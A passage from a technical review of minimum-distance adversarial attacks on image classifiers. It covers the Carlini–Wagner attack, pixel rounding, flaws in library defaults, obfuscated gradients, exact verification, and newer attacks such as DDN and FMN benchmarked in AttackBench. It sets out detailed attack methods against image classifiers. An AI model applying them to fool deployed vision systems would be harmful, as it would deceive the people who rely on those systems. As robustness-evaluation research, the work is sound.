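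The L2 length of the change is 1.62 levels before rounding, 1.41 after rounding and 2.24 after the repair. Greedy repair doesn't always find the shortest change. Here, raising all four pixels by one level would also work, with a length of 2.

According to the paper, the greedy search never failed, and all the reported success rates account for rounding. It also says that earlier work mostly ignored rounding, which mattered less for attacks that changed each pixel by 10%.

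#### How much rounding removes

Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020), in *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?*, analysed when rounding destroys an attack, modelling the change to the image as a random vector of fixed length. For an ImageNet-sized image, rounding shortens this vector when the root-mean-square change per pixel value is below about 0.28 levels, because most values then round back to the original.

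The same model gives a rough estimate of how rounding affects Carlini and Wagner's results. The last column below shows the average share of the change in logits that remains after rounding, assuming the logits are linear in the input and the perturbation points along their gradient.

| Attack | Mean L2 distance | Typical change in levels | Effect that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, random target | 1.76 | 16 | about 100% |
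| CIFAR-10, random target | 0.33 | 1.5 | about 100% |
| ImageNet, random target | 0.96 | 0.47 | 98% |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 0.32 | 0.16 | 3% |

Real changes are less even than this model assumes, so more than 3% would probably survive rounding in the last row. Still, rounding matters little for MNIST but can undo an untargeted attack on a large photograph.

A minimal example can fail after rounding even when the survival rate is near 100%, because rounding also adds a small random error. On CIFAR-10, by the same arithmetic, this error is typically about 0.3% of the original gap. The target class in a minimal example often leads by less than that, so the error can decide whether the attack succeeds. Setting κ to about 1% of the original gap should usually absorb the error, and in the linear case it lengthens the change by only 1%.

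Bonnet and colleagues picked four images that needed visible changes to fool an adversarially trained network. They attacked each image with an L2 version of PGD, on that network and on an ordinary one. After rounding, seven of the eight results no longer worked, including some whose typical change was 7 to 10 levels.

#### A better way to round

Their remedy lets each pixel go either up or down to a whole level, and chooses between the two as follows:

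1. Compute the gradient of the classification loss at the attack's output.
2. Start from the choice with the least distortion, which rounds every change towards zero.
3. For each pixel where rounding the other way would help the attack, divide the added squared distortion by the expected gain.
4. Switch pixels in order of this ratio, cheapest first, and use a binary search on the real classifier to find how many switches are needed.

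In the four-pixel example, the starting choice changes only the fourth pixel, by one level. The ratios are 5, 5, 3.3 and 4.3, so the method switches the third pixel and then the fourth, and produces the same image as the greedy repair. On ImageNet, the search needs one gradient and at most 18 further passes through the classifier, while a repair that changes one pixel at a time could need thousands.

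Bonnet and colleagues tested the effect of rounding on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Ordinary rounding ruined the Carlini–Wagner attack on an undefended network, while their rounding method kept the attack's success rate at each distortion almost unchanged. They also found that 88% of 25 papers on adversarial attacks from two 2019 conferences proposed attacks whose outputs weren't valid images.

*Generating Adversarial Images in Quantized Domains* (Bonnet, Furon and Bas, 2022) extends the method to JPEG files. JPEG rounds the image's frequency components rather than its pixels, so an adversarial example that still works when saved as a PNG can fail when saved as a JPEG. The paper reports that its rounding adds no distortion and that the resulting JPEG images also challenge defences based on JPEG compression.

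An evaluator should therefore judge success on the saved image by writing the file, reloading it, running the model's normal preprocessing and checking the label. The evaluator should also measure the distance on the reloaded image. For systems that accept continuous inputs, the unrounded distance is the right one. A report should say which distance it gives.

The same arithmetic helps check published figures. Any valid image that differs from the original has an L∞ distance of at least 1/255, or about 0.0039. Carlini and Wagner give a best-case mean of 0.002 for distilled CIFAR-10 networks. Even if a fifth of the images needed no change, the mean should be at least 0.0031. The 0.002 is either a misprint, perhaps for 0.02, or a distance measured before rounding.

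### Limiting the number of changed pixels or the largest change

#### The L0 attack

The L0 distance counts changed pixels, so it has no useful gradient. Carlini and Wagner get around this by running the L2 attack repeatedly on fewer and fewer pixels:

1. Run the L2 attack with every pixel free to change.
2. Estimate how much each pixel contributes, by multiplying its change by the rate at which the logit gap responds to it.
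3. Freeze the pixel that contributes least at its original value.
4. Run the L2 attack again from the previous solution, and repeat until it fails. Return the last success.

The attack should freeze the pixel whose change contributes least to closing the gap, which is not always the pixel that changed least. If one pixel has changed by 0.3 and closes the gap by 1 per unit of change, it contributes 0.3. If another has changed by only 0.1 but closes the gap by 6 per unit, it contributes 0.6, so the attack should freeze the first. Freezing the pixel with the smallest change instead gave L0 distances 1.5 times as high.

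Two details can cause errors when implementing this from the paper. As printed, the rule freezes the pixel with the smallest product gᵢ · δᵢ, where g is the gradient of the loss. Useful changes lower the loss, so their products are negative, and the rule would freeze the most useful pixel first. The margin loss is also flat once the target class has the highest logit, which makes its gradient zero, so the implementation has to use the gradient of the logit gap without the cut-off.

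In his code for this attack, Carlini ranks pixels by the absolute size of the product and freezes several per round, up to about 0.3 times the square root of the number of changed pixels. When 400 pixels have changed, the limit is six. This saves many rounds but could freeze a pixel that a slower search would have left free to change.

The attack ends with a set of pixels it can't shrink further, which may not be the smallest possible set. For random targets on MNIST, it still changed only 16 pixels on average, while the older pixel-changing attack changed 45 or 56, depending on the version.

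#### The L∞ attack

L∞ has a gradient almost everywhere, but that gradient only affects the pixel that has changed most. Suppose two pixels have changed by 0.50 and 0.49. The penalty pushes the first down to 0.48, while the margin loss pushes the second up to 0.51. The next step does the reverse, and the optimiser can go back and forth without reducing the larger change.

Carlini and Wagner therefore penalise every change above a threshold τ:

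minimise c · f(x + δ) + Σᵢ (|δᵢ| − τ)⁺

The penalty now applies to each of the two pixels in the example whenever its change exceeds τ. The threshold τ starts at 1. Each time the attack succeeds with every change below τ, the threshold falls by 10% and the attack continues from the last solution. It stops when it can no longer get every change below τ. The published formula omits the absolute value, so as written it would not penalize darkening a pixel.

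Because τ falls in steps of 10%, small differences between L∞ results don't mean much. τ needs about 42 reductions to get below 0.013, the mean for random targets on CIFAR-10. Nicolae and colleagues' library replaces the shrinking threshold with a fixed limit ε, which makes its L∞ version a fixed-budget attack. To find a minimum distance with it, an evaluator has to search over ε separately.

The L∞ attack's advantage over earlier work is small. For random targets on CIFAR-10, the iterative gradient sign method, which repeats small steps of the fast gradient sign method, needed a mean L∞ distortion of 0.014, compared with 0.013 for the new attack. In the best case, the iterative method needed less distortion than the new attack (0.0078 compared with 0.0092), although the paper says its attacks found closer examples on every dataset and for every distance metric.

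The paper also says that flipping the lowest bit of each pixel can give an ImageNet photograph any desired label. But its mean distortions are 0.006 for random targets and 0.01 for the least likely class, or about 1.5 and 2.6 pixel levels. Only the untargeted mean of 0.004 matches a change of one level.

### What libraries do by default

Two evaluators can both report "the Carlini–Wagner attack" even if one ran 1,800 times as many iterations as the other. *Source code for hyperion.torch.adv_attacks.carlini_wagner* (Villalba, 2020) stays close to the original settings, with 10,000 iterations, a step size of 0.01 and a first c of 0.001. The Perceptron Robustness Benchmark searches less, and MindSpore's *mindarmour.adv_robustness.attacks.carlini_wagner* has the same defaults. Torchattacks omits the search for c to save time.

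| Implementation | Values of c | First c | Iterations per c | Step size | Total iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini's L2 code | 9 | 0.001 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 90,000 |
| Perceptron | 5 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.005 | 5,000 |
| MindSpore | 5 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.005 | 5,000 |
| torchattacks | 1 | 1 | 50 | 0.01 | 50 |

A search that tries five values of c, starting at 0.01, can reach 100. That covers most of the useful values that Rony and colleagues found on MNIST, but if the attack first succeeds on the fifth try, no tries are left to refine c. A thousand steps of 0.005 move w by at most about 5, which is too little for a black pixel that starts at w = −7.25 to reach a pixel value of 0.05.

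The torchattacks defaults are suitable only for a quick look at an undefended model. In the linear example, c has to be at least 2, so an exact minimiser with the default c of 1 would stop halfway to the boundary. Fifty steps of 0.01 can take a mid-grey pixel from 0.50 to about 0.73, which is plenty for a photograph. But they leave little time for the distance term to remove unnecessary changes.

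Its code also has three traps that no choice of settings will fix:

- A pixel at exactly 0 or 1 gets an infinite w, and its gradient is zero. It never moves. On MNIST, this freezes most of the image.
- The code finds the target's logit by setting all the others to zero and taking the maximum, so a negative target logit counts as 0. For logits of 5, −3 and 2 with the second class as target, the loss is 5 when it should be 8, and it contains nothing that would raise the target's logit.
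- If the attack fails, it returns the original image. Anyone who averages distances over all the returned images will count each failure as a distance of zero.

The second trap is worst for models that return log-probabilities, as many PyTorch classifiers do. Log-probabilities work as well as logits in the margin loss because they differ from the logits only by a constant. But they are never positive, so torchattacks computes a margin loss of zero for every image. That loss then provides no gradient for the attack, and the model looks completely robust.

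Adding the same large constant to every output avoids this problem without changing any prediction. Carlini avoids it by using a sum instead of a maximum to get the target's output, and by subtracting 10,000 from the target's entry when looking for the largest rival. An evaluator can unfreeze black and white pixels by applying a shrink factor to the image before the attack.

A well-tested attack library reduces the risk of coding errors, but a correctly implemented attack can still fail on a model whose gradients are misleading. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* is therefore too optimistic when it says that the library's users can be assured that high accuracy on a benchmark corresponds to a robust model.

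### When the gradients mislead

The best-known study of such failures is *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018). They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to resist white-box attacks, but without proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, their term for gradient masking caused by a defence's design. They broke six of these completely and one partially, within the limits on the attacker stated for each defence.

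Under the new attacks, six of the seven defences classified between 0% and 9% of images correctly, and the seventh classified 55% correctly. The remaining two defences used adversarial training, which trains the model on adversarial examples, and the attacks didn't lower their robustness below what was claimed. One kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ limit of 0.031. These results are good evidence that silent attack failures were common at the time, though nine papers from one conference aren't enough to estimate a general rate.

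The study describes three causes, each with its own remedy.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defence includes a step that isn't differentiable or is numerically unstable. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel with a string of zeros and ones. With ten levels, 0.64 and 0.65 both become 1111110000, so the gradient between them is zero. The remedy is to run the defence normally when computing the logits, but to replace that step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If a defence only cleans up the image slightly, the approximation can be the identity. Athalye and colleagues found that using the approximation for both the logits and the gradient worked much less well, or not at all.

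Defences that randomly alter the image or the network produce stochastic gradients. A gradient from one random draw can point in a poor direction, so the attack should average gradients over several draws at every step. Averaging over 30 draws requires about 30 times as much computation per iteration.

Vanishing and exploding gradients often come from defences that run a network many times in a loop, for instance to move an image closer to the training data. The attack can avoid them with another change of variables. The new function produces only images that the loop would leave unchanged, much as tanh produces only images inside the box, so the attack can skip the loop when it computes gradients.

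Obfuscation can also be accidental. *Improved Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* examines networks that store their weights at low precision to save memory. These networks looked robust because their gradients vanished, and rescaling the logits with a temperature helped the attacks. Quantizing the weights is unrelated to rounding the image, despite the similar name.

#### Five warning signs

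Athalye and colleagues list five signs of obfuscated gradients. They mostly describe fixed-budget attacks, so they need some translation for a minimum-norm attack:

- *One-step attacks beat iterative ones.* If the fast gradient sign method finds an example closer than the Carlini–Wagner attack does, the longer search has probably got stuck.
- *Black-box attacks beat white-box ones.* The evaluator can attack a similar undefended model, transfer the results and compare the distances.
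- *Unbounded attacks don't always succeed.* The Carlini–Wagner attack has no distortion limit, so every failure is a warning sign, provided the search for c went high enough.
- *Random sampling finds adversarial examples.* The study suggests trying 100,000 or more random points within the distance that the attack reported.
- *A larger distortion limit doesn't increase success.* This sign can't appear in a curve made from minimum distances, because the share of images within the limit can only rise as the limit grows. It requires separate fixed-budget runs.

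If random sampling finds no adversarial examples, that is very weak evidence that none exist nearby. In the linear example with 784 pixels, a change of length 2 along the gradient reaches the target, but a random change of the same length would reach it only in a 28-standard-deviation event. Testing whether adversarial examples transfer from another model is a much more demanding check. The study warns that the five signs may not catch every case.

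#### Telling the faults apart

Several faults can make a model seem hard to attack, and it helps to check for the simple ones before attributing the result to the defence. For example, Carlini's L0 code requires pixels between −0.5 and 0.5, so an image scaled from 0 to 1 produces undefined values wherever a pixel is brighter than mid-grey. It also stops with an error if the model's outputs all lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, since they are then almost certainly probabilities.

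Randomised models can also make an attack look stronger than it is. Suppose a model assigns an image to the target class once in every hundred tries. The attack checks for success in every iteration and records any it finds, so 1,000 iterations near that image will almost certainly produce a recorded success. The reported distance is then for an image that fails 99% of the time.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
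|---|---|---|
| Many failures, and the failed images have hardly changed | c too small | Look up the largest c tried, and allow one 100 times larger |
| Distances fall when the runs are longer | Too few steps | Keep doubling the iterations until the median settles |
| Undefined values, or low accuracy before the first step | Wrong input scaling | Classify the image rebuilt from the starting w, and compare its logits with the original's |
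| The loss starts near 1 and barely falls | Probabilities passed as logits | See whether the outputs lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1 |
| Failures at every c, while transferred examples succeed | Gradient masking | Look for zero gradients and non-differentiable steps, and replace those steps in the gradient |
| The same image succeeds on one try and fails on the next | Randomised model | Classify the saved image 100 times, and average gradients during the attack |
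| Success in memory, failure after saving | Rounding | Repair the rounded image, or set a small κ |
| Failed attacks with a distance of zero | The library returned the original image | Count successes by label and leave failures out of the mean, or treat them as infinite in a median |

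## How close the attack comes to the true minimum

Researchers have judged how close the Carlini–Wagner attack comes to d*, the distance to the nearest adversarial example, by comparing it with other attacks and by running exact solvers on networks small enough to allow it.

### The 2016 comparison

The main competing L2 attack in 2016 was DeepFool, which Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues published in 2015. It treats the network as linear around the current image, because the nearest point on a linear classifier's boundary has an exact formula. In the linear example from the search for c, where the gap is m = 4 and its gradient has length ‖g‖ = 2, DeepFool would take one step of length m/‖g‖ = 2 along the gradient. Real networks are nonlinear, so DeepFool repeats the step until the label changes. It accepts any wrong class and stops as soon as it reaches one, without trying to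 shorten the change afterward.

Carlini and Wagner reimplemented DeepFool and reported these mean L2 distances. Both attacks succeeded on every image.

| | Carlini–Wagner | DeepFool | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, best case | 1.36 | 2.11 | 1.6 |
| CIFAR-10, best case | 0.17 | 0.85 | 5.0 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 0.32 | 0.91 | 2.8 |

The paper says its L0 and L2 attacks need 2 to 10 times less distortion than the best earlier ones, which slightly overstates the improvement. On MNIST, the ratio is below 2. The only tenfold gap is for L0 on the hardest CIFAR-10 targets, where the new attack changed 24 pixels and an older attack changed 240. Another version of that older attack changed 150, so the improvement over the best earlier result is about sixfold.

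The new attacks achieved shorter distances but were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier L2 and L∞ attacks, and about 10 times slower than the iterative gradient sign method. Carlini and Wagner give no exact times, because some of their implementations ran hundreds of attacks in parallel and others didn't, but they report that no attack took longer than a few minutes per image.

### Exact distances on small networks

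In 2017, Carlini and colleagues directly measured how far the attack is from d*, which beating DeepFool doesn't show. They used the Reluplex search that narrows the gap between the upper and lower bounds. Their MNIST network had three layers of 24 hidden units, about 20,000 weights and 97% accuracy. They took ten images, attacked all nine wrong classes of each, and repeated the 90 runs on an adversarially trained copy of the network.

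Reluplex handles only linear constraints and ReLU units, and an L2 limit is quadratic. They therefore ran the Carlini–Wagner attack with L∞ and L1 distances instead. For the runs that Reluplex finished, the results were:

| Network | Distance | Runs finished | Carlini–Wagner mean | Exact mean | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | L∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary | L1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
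| Adversarially trained | L∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained | L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The 34.9% figure is best ignored because it comes from only six runs. The other rows suggest that the attack's distances were about 6% to 12% too long. On the ordinary network, however, the L∞ runs that finished were the ones with nearby adversarial examples. The attack's mean distance was 0.042 on those 38 runs and 0.063 on all 90, and the true gap for the other 52 is unknown. The "exact" distances are also accurate only to within 0.001, which is nearly 3% of a distance of 0.038.

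The average gap was 12%, but in many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% below the attack's result. The errors also clustered by image. For one handwritten 9, the true minimum was between 21% and 47% lower, depending on the target. In the most extreme cases, gradient descent had started by moving away from the nearest example and settled in a worse local minimum.

Carlini and colleagues confirmed this by taking a small step from the original image towards the known minimum before running gradient descent, which then found that minimum. Taking random steps first did not help significantly, which suggests that the random starts recommended in the 2016 paper may not help much either.

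The attack's errors matter less when comparing average robustness than when comparing results on a single image. On the 35 runs that Reluplex finished for both networks, adversarial training raised the mean exact distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The mean distance found by the attack rose from 0.042 to 0.18, a factor of 4.3, so it estimated the average improvement closely. But in 7 of the 35 runs, the exact distance was smaller after adversarial training, by an average of 12.8%. An attack that is typically off by 12% can't reliably detect a difference of that size on one image.

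#### A larger check

*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) reports a much larger comparison, with about 2,300 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each dataset, they trained three small architectures in three ways, for 18 networks in total, with about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters each. They computed the exact distances with MIPVerify, a solver based on mixed-integer programming, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here those variables represent whether each ReLU is on or off.

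For each image, the solver's minimum distance was compared with the closest result from a pool of seven untargeted L∞ attacks. The pool contained Carlini–Wagner, DeepFool, PGD, two gradient sign methods, the boundary-following attack described below and random noise. Its distances were on average 4.1% too long on MNIST and 2.2% too long on CIFAR-10. The Carlini–Wagner attack's own average gap on the same images must be at least as large, because the pool keeps the best of seven results for every image.

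More computation hardly narrowed the gaps. A faster set of parameters, which took about eight hours on one desktop computer, gave gaps of 4.7% and 2.0%. This fits the 2017 finding that much of the error comes from local minima, since running an attack for longer doesn't get it out of a local minimum.

The pool's errors were also so regular that a straight line fitted to its distances explained over 99% of the variation in the exact ones. Marro and Lombardi point out that an attack that always overshoots by 10% would be as useful as an exact one, since an evaluator could correct for the overshoot. But a corrected distance is an estimate and no longer an upper bound. The evaluator also needs exact distances to fit the line, and has no way to get them for a large network.

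#### Why these checks do not scale

A ReLU network is linear once the set of active units is fixed. With 72 hidden units, there are up to 2⁷², or about 5 × 10²¹, possible sets. A solver can rule out most of them in bulk, but each extra unit can double the number. The L1 distance made this worse in the 2017 study because Carlini and colleagues had to encode each pixel's absolute change with its own ReLU. This added 784 units to the network's 72, and only six runs on the ordinary network finished.

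Verifying ReLU networks was already known to be NP-complete, and Marro and Lombardi prove the same for the narrower question of whether an untargeted adversarial example exists within a given L∞ limit. Their experiment took about 45,000 core-hours, or roughly one hour for each pair of image and network, but MIPVerify still failed to prove an optimum for 12% of the MNIST examples and 16% of the CIFAR-10 examples. Marro and Lombardi excluded these examples.

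WideResNet-28-10, a common CIFAR-10 classifier, has about 36 million parameters, over 400 times as many as the largest network in this test. With ordinary training, the small networks also reached only 48% to 56% accuracy on CIFAR-10. I expect the attack's errors on bigger networks to be small on average and occasionally large too, but no exact measurement confirms this.

### Attacks that do without the search over c

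Later minimum-norm attacks aim for the same minimum with far fewer iterations. They replace the outer search over c with a quantity that changes during a single run, and they drop the tanh change of variables. Four of the five attacks below instead clip the pixels to the box after each step, and the fifth accounts for the box when computing the step.

#### DDN: a radius that grows and shrinks

Rony and colleagues call their attack decoupled direction and norm (DDN), because it handles the direction of the change separately from its length. It keeps a radius R, which sets the length of the change δ, and repeats four steps:

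1. Add to δ a step of length α in the direction that most reduces the target's cross-entropy.
2. Multiply R by 1 − γ if the last image reached the target, or by 1 + γ if it didn't. The usual γ is 0.05.
3. Rescale δ to length R.
4. Clip every pixel of x + δ to the range from 0 to 1.

The attack returns the successful adversarial example closest to the original input from the whole run. Because the attack fixes the length of each step, multiplying the logits by 100 has little effect unless the gradient rounds to zero.

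For example, suppose both pixels of a two-pixel image start at 0.5, the current change δ is (0.3, 0.4), and R is its length, 0.5. The changed image, (0.8, 0.9), reaches the target. The next gradient step has size α = 0.1 and brightens only the first pixel, so δ becomes (0.4, 0.4), with length 0.566. Because (0.8, 0.9) reached the target, R shrinks to 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475. Rescaling δ to this length gives (0.336, 0.336) and a new image of (0.836, 0.836). If (0.8, 0.9) had missed the target, R would have grown to 0.525 and the new image would have been (0.871, 0.871).

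In the linear example, where d* = 2, the direction is correct from the start and only the radius R needs adjusting. Starting from R = 1, the first 15 updates follow failures and raise R to 1 × 1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.079, which succeeds. The next update cuts R to 1.975, which fails, and the one after that raises it to 2.074. Each such pair multiplies R by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, so the successful radius slowly shrinks. After 45 updates it is 2.002, only 0.1% above the minimum.

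On MNIST, Rony and colleagues' DDN attack got within 5% of the Carlini–Wagner attack's distance in 100 iterations, while the Carlini–Wagner attack used 54,007. The Carlini–Wagner attack still found slightly closer examples when it ran nine values of c with up to 10,000 iterations each. According to the 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, DDN also took first place for untargeted attacks and third for targeted ones in a competition at the NeurIPS 2018 machine-learning conference.

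#### FMN: a radius from the logit gap

Maura Pintor and colleagues published the fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) in 2021. It also adjusts a radius, but it uses the size of the logit gap to choose the first values. Let h be the rival's logit minus the target's, with no cut-off. Until the attack first succeeds, it sets

R = ‖δ‖ + h/‖∇h‖

This is DeepFool's linear estimate of the remaining distance. In the linear example, the first radius is 0 + 4/2 = 2, so FMN starts at a radius that DDN takes 15 updates to pass. After its first success, FMN uses DDN's rule for R, shrinking it after a success and growing it after a failure, but with a γ that decreases during the run. After a success, it also caps R at the length of the shortest successful perturbation so far.

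FMN takes a gradient step of controlled length, as DDN does, but then projects δ back to length R only if it is longer than R. The same method works for L0, L1, L2 and L∞, with a different projection for each distance and a matching norm for the gradient in the formula.

#### ALMA: a constant that corrects itself

*Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, which Rony also co-wrote, introduced an attack called ALMA. It keeps a weight on the loss, as Carlini and Wagner do, but updates that weight as it goes. The textbook version of the method minimises

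‖δ‖² + [max(0, μ + ρh)² − μ²] / (2ρ)

and then updates the weight μ, called a multiplier:

μ ← max(0, μ + ρh)

The multiplier rises while the target is behind and falls once it leads. The second weight, ρ, controls how fast. For the linear example with ρ = 0.5 and a first μ of 1, exact minimisation gives:

| Round | μ | Length of change | Gap left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 0.5 |
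| 3 | 1.75 | 1.875 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 1.9375 | 0.125 |

The multiplier approaches 2, the threshold c* for this example, and the length approaches d* = 2. A squared margin loss with a fixed weight never reaches this length (see the earlier discussion of exact penalties). Updating the multiplier removes that problem without an infinite weight.

ALMA changes the textbook rule in several ways. It takes only one gradient step between updates because solving each round exactly would be slow. It averages each new μ with the old one to prevent sudden jumps, and uses a smoother penalty function and a scale-free loss similar to DLR. ALMA also increases ρ if the attack isn't making progress.

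#### PDPGD: two players

Alexander Matyasko and Lap-Pui Chau's primal-dual attacks, from 2021, treat the problem as a game. One player changes the image to reduce ‖δ‖ + λh, and the other changes the weight λ to make failure expensive. In its basic form, each iteration makes two updates:

δ ← δ − α∇(‖δ‖ + λh)

λ ← max(0, λ + ηh)

With λ = 1, a gap of 4 and η = 0.1, the weight rises to 1.4 after one step. If the target later leads by 2, the weight falls by 0.2.

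This simple version, PDGD, suits L2. Primal-dual *proximal* gradient descent (PDPGD) handles distances with kinks. It takes the gradient step on the loss alone and then applies an exact formula for the distance term. For L1, that formula is the same kind of shrinkage the elastic-net attack uses.

#### The Brendel attack: following the boundary

Wieland Brendel and colleagues took a different approach in 2019. Their attack starts from an image that already has the wrong label, such as a photograph of the target class, and moves along the decision boundary towards the original. At each iteration it finds the step s that minimises

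‖x′ + s − x‖

subject to three limits. By a linear estimate, the step must end on the boundary, which means ∇h · s = −h. It can't be longer than a set limit, because the linear estimate is good only nearby. And every pixel of x′ + s must stay between 0 and 1.

Suppose the original image is (0.5, 0.5), and the classifier gives the target label whenever the first pixel is at least 0.7. The attack is at (0.7, 0.8), a distance of 0.36 from the original, and moves in steps of 0.1. Changing the first pixel would take it off the boundary, so it darkens the second to 0.7, which cuts the distance to 0.28. Two more steps reach (0.7, 0.5), the nearest adversarial example, at a distance of 0.2.

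This attack has no constant to tune, but it needs a starting image with the right label. An implementation can fail to find one, as the next comparison shows.

### AttackBench

Papers that introduce a new attack usually report that it outperforms earlier ones, but the earlier attacks are often badly tuned or given less computing time. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) tried to compare attacks fairly. They collected 102 implementations of about 20 attacks from six public libraries and the original authors' code. They ran all of them on the full CIFAR-10 test set with five models, and 35 of them on 5,000 ImageNet photographs with four models. That makes 650 pairings of an implementation with a model, although the paper gives a total of 815.

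Each attack could make 2,000 passes through the model per image, counting forward and backward passes separately, which allows about 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. A wrapper around the model counts the passes and, once they run out, returns a correct prediction with a zero gradient so that the attack can't improve. The wrapper also saves the closest adversarial example the attack tries, so an implementation isn't penalized for returning its last image instead of its best one.

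#### The optimality score

To score an attack, Cinà and colleagues first take the shortest distance that any implementation found for each image. These distances stand in for the unknown true minima. They then compare robustness curves:

score = (qL − A) / (qL − A*)

Here q is the model's accuracy on unaltered images, and L is the distance at which the combined best results reduce accuracy to zero. A is the area under the attack's curve up to L, and A* is the area under the best curve. An attack that matches the best result on every image scores 100%, while one that finds no adversarial example within L scores 0%. The global score averages this score over the models.

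An attack can score 95% even if its distances are more than 5% above the minimum. Suppose a model classifies three images correctly, with best distances of 0.2, 0.4 and 1.0, and an attack's distances are always 25% too long. L is 1, A* is 0.533 and A is 0.583, so the score is 0.417/0.467, or 89%. If the hardest image had a best distance of 4 instead of 1, an attack with the same 25% error would score 98%. One very robust image can make every attack look nearly optimal, but the scores are still useful for ranking attacks on the same model.

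#### How the Carlini–Wagner attack scored

These are the L2 scores of five Carlini–Wagner implementations on the CIFAR-10 models, with a DDN implementation for comparison. ART is the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, and AdvLib is a library that Rony co-wrote. The second model has a certified defence, and the third had adversarial training meant to generalise to unseen attacks. The fourth relies on obfuscated gradients, and the fifth had adversarial training with extra data. The last column gives the unweighted mean of the five scores.

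| Implementation | Undefended | Certified | Unseen attacks | Obfuscated | Extra data | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvLib | 96.0 | 58.2 | 81.3 | 79.0 | 94.4 | 81.8 |
| Foolbox | 95.8 | 58.3 | 77.0 | 67.3 | 94.4 | 78.6 |
| CleverHans | 95.5 | 44.0 | 95.2 | 61.2 | 95.5 | 78.3 |
| ART | 84.8 | 46.6 | 88.6 | 58.0 | 68.8 | 69.4 |
| torchattacks | 65.3 | 60.3 | 44.8 | 69.3 | 84.4 | 64.8 |
| DDN (Foolbox) | 98.0 | 88.7 | 97.9 | 83.2 | 96.6 | 92.9 |

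The better Carlini–Wagner versions are within about 3 points of the best attack on the undefended model and the one trained with extra data, but they are much further behind on the certified and obfuscated models. DDN and APGD, the improved PGD from Croce and Hein, share the top L2 score of 92.9%, followed by targeted APGD at 92.2%, PDGD at 91.7% and FMN at 90.8%.

ALMA replaces the search over c but averages only 76%, below three of the Carlini–Wagner versions, so replacing that search doesn't necessarily make an attack more reliable. ALMA is the best attack on the model trained with extra data and ties for best on the undefended model, but it drops to 38% on the obfuscated model.

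For L∞, the Carlini–Wagner attack was among the five worst, scoring about 62%. On one model, AdvLib's L∞ version scored 0.6% even though it succeeded on every image, so its perturbations must have been far too large.

The budget puts the Carlini–Wagner attack at a disadvantage. Cinà and colleagues had to cut it from its usual 90,000 iterations per target to about 1,000. Divided equally among nine values of c, that would leave 111 iterations for each. The scores therefore show how the attack performs with few iterations. They don't contradict Rony and colleagues' result that it slightly beats DDN on MNIST when it runs for much longer.

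The runs were all untargeted, with the partial exception of targeted APGD, which attacks several classes and keeps the closest successful example. The attacks could rank differently for a single chosen target.

#### Scores that the formula cannot explain

Some entries don't fit the published definition. On the undefended CIFAR-10 model, torchattacks' version of APGD made one forward pass and no backward passes. Its success rate was 5.2%, presumably from images the model already misclassified. The formula should give it a score of about 0%, but the table lists 66.2%.

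The most likely explanation is that the calculation mishandled failures, though this is a guess. Any score with a low success rate is therefore suspect. In the table above, these include the scores for the torchattacks and ART versions on the model trained with extra data, where they succeeded on 73% and 61% of images, and several scores on the certified and obfuscated models. The Foolbox row is the most reliable for the Carlini–Wagner attack, because that version succeeded on at least 99% of images for every model.

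#### The same attack in different libraries

The differences between implementations can be larger than the differences between attacks. On the undefended model, implementations of the Carlini–Wagner attack score between 65% and 96%. The torchattacks version, which doesn't search for c, used only about 200 iterations on that model. ART's version made 1,524 backward passes and 475 forward passes. Cinà and colleagues attribute the extra backward passes to code that computes the gradients of two logits separately, when one backward pass could give the gradient of their difference.

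Other attacks vary just as much:

- FMN for L2 averages 91% in AdvLib and 54% in Foolbox.
- APGD for L1 scores 91% in the original code and 26% in ART. ART starts the attack from five random points by default instead of one, which uses up the budget before the attack can try smaller distances.
- APGD for L2 on ImageNet scores 96% in AdvLib and 36% in the original code. AdvLib uses the DLR loss by default, while the original runs used cross-entropy.
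- DDN in AdvLib scores 82% on the model trained for unseen attacks, and 98% in a variant labelled NQ. The letters probably stand for "no quantization", in which case rounding to 256 levels accounts for the gap.

The Brendel attack's L2 score of 31% belongs in the same category. On the undefended model, Foolbox's version made 634 forward passes and no backward passes, so it apparently used its budget looking for a starting image. The score therefore doesn't measure how well following the boundary works. The original code had a related fault and crashed if any image in a batch lacked an adversarial starting point.

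Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) summarise these results in *Evaluating the Evaluators* without adding new scores. They name DDN, PDPGD, APGD and the L0 attack σ-zero as the most consistent performers, and warn against using library code without checking it. They attribute the 91% for L1 APGD to AdvLib, but AdvLib's entries average about 81%.

Nearly all of the top attacks in the benchmark control the length of their steps independently of the gradient's size. None of the top-ranked ones uses a fixed step size, and few use Adam. The standard Carlini–Wagner attack uses Adam with a fixed step size, so reducing the step size during each run is an obvious improvement to try. These features may explain why the top attacks do well, but Cinà and colleagues didn't test each one separately.

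### When the original attack is still a sensible choice

For a quick untargeted L2 test, DDN or FMN is a better default than the Carlini–Wagner attack. They take about as much compute as one Carlini–Wagner run with a single value of c, and they avoid the failures that occur when c is too small. For L∞, there is little reason to use the Carlini–Wagner attack.

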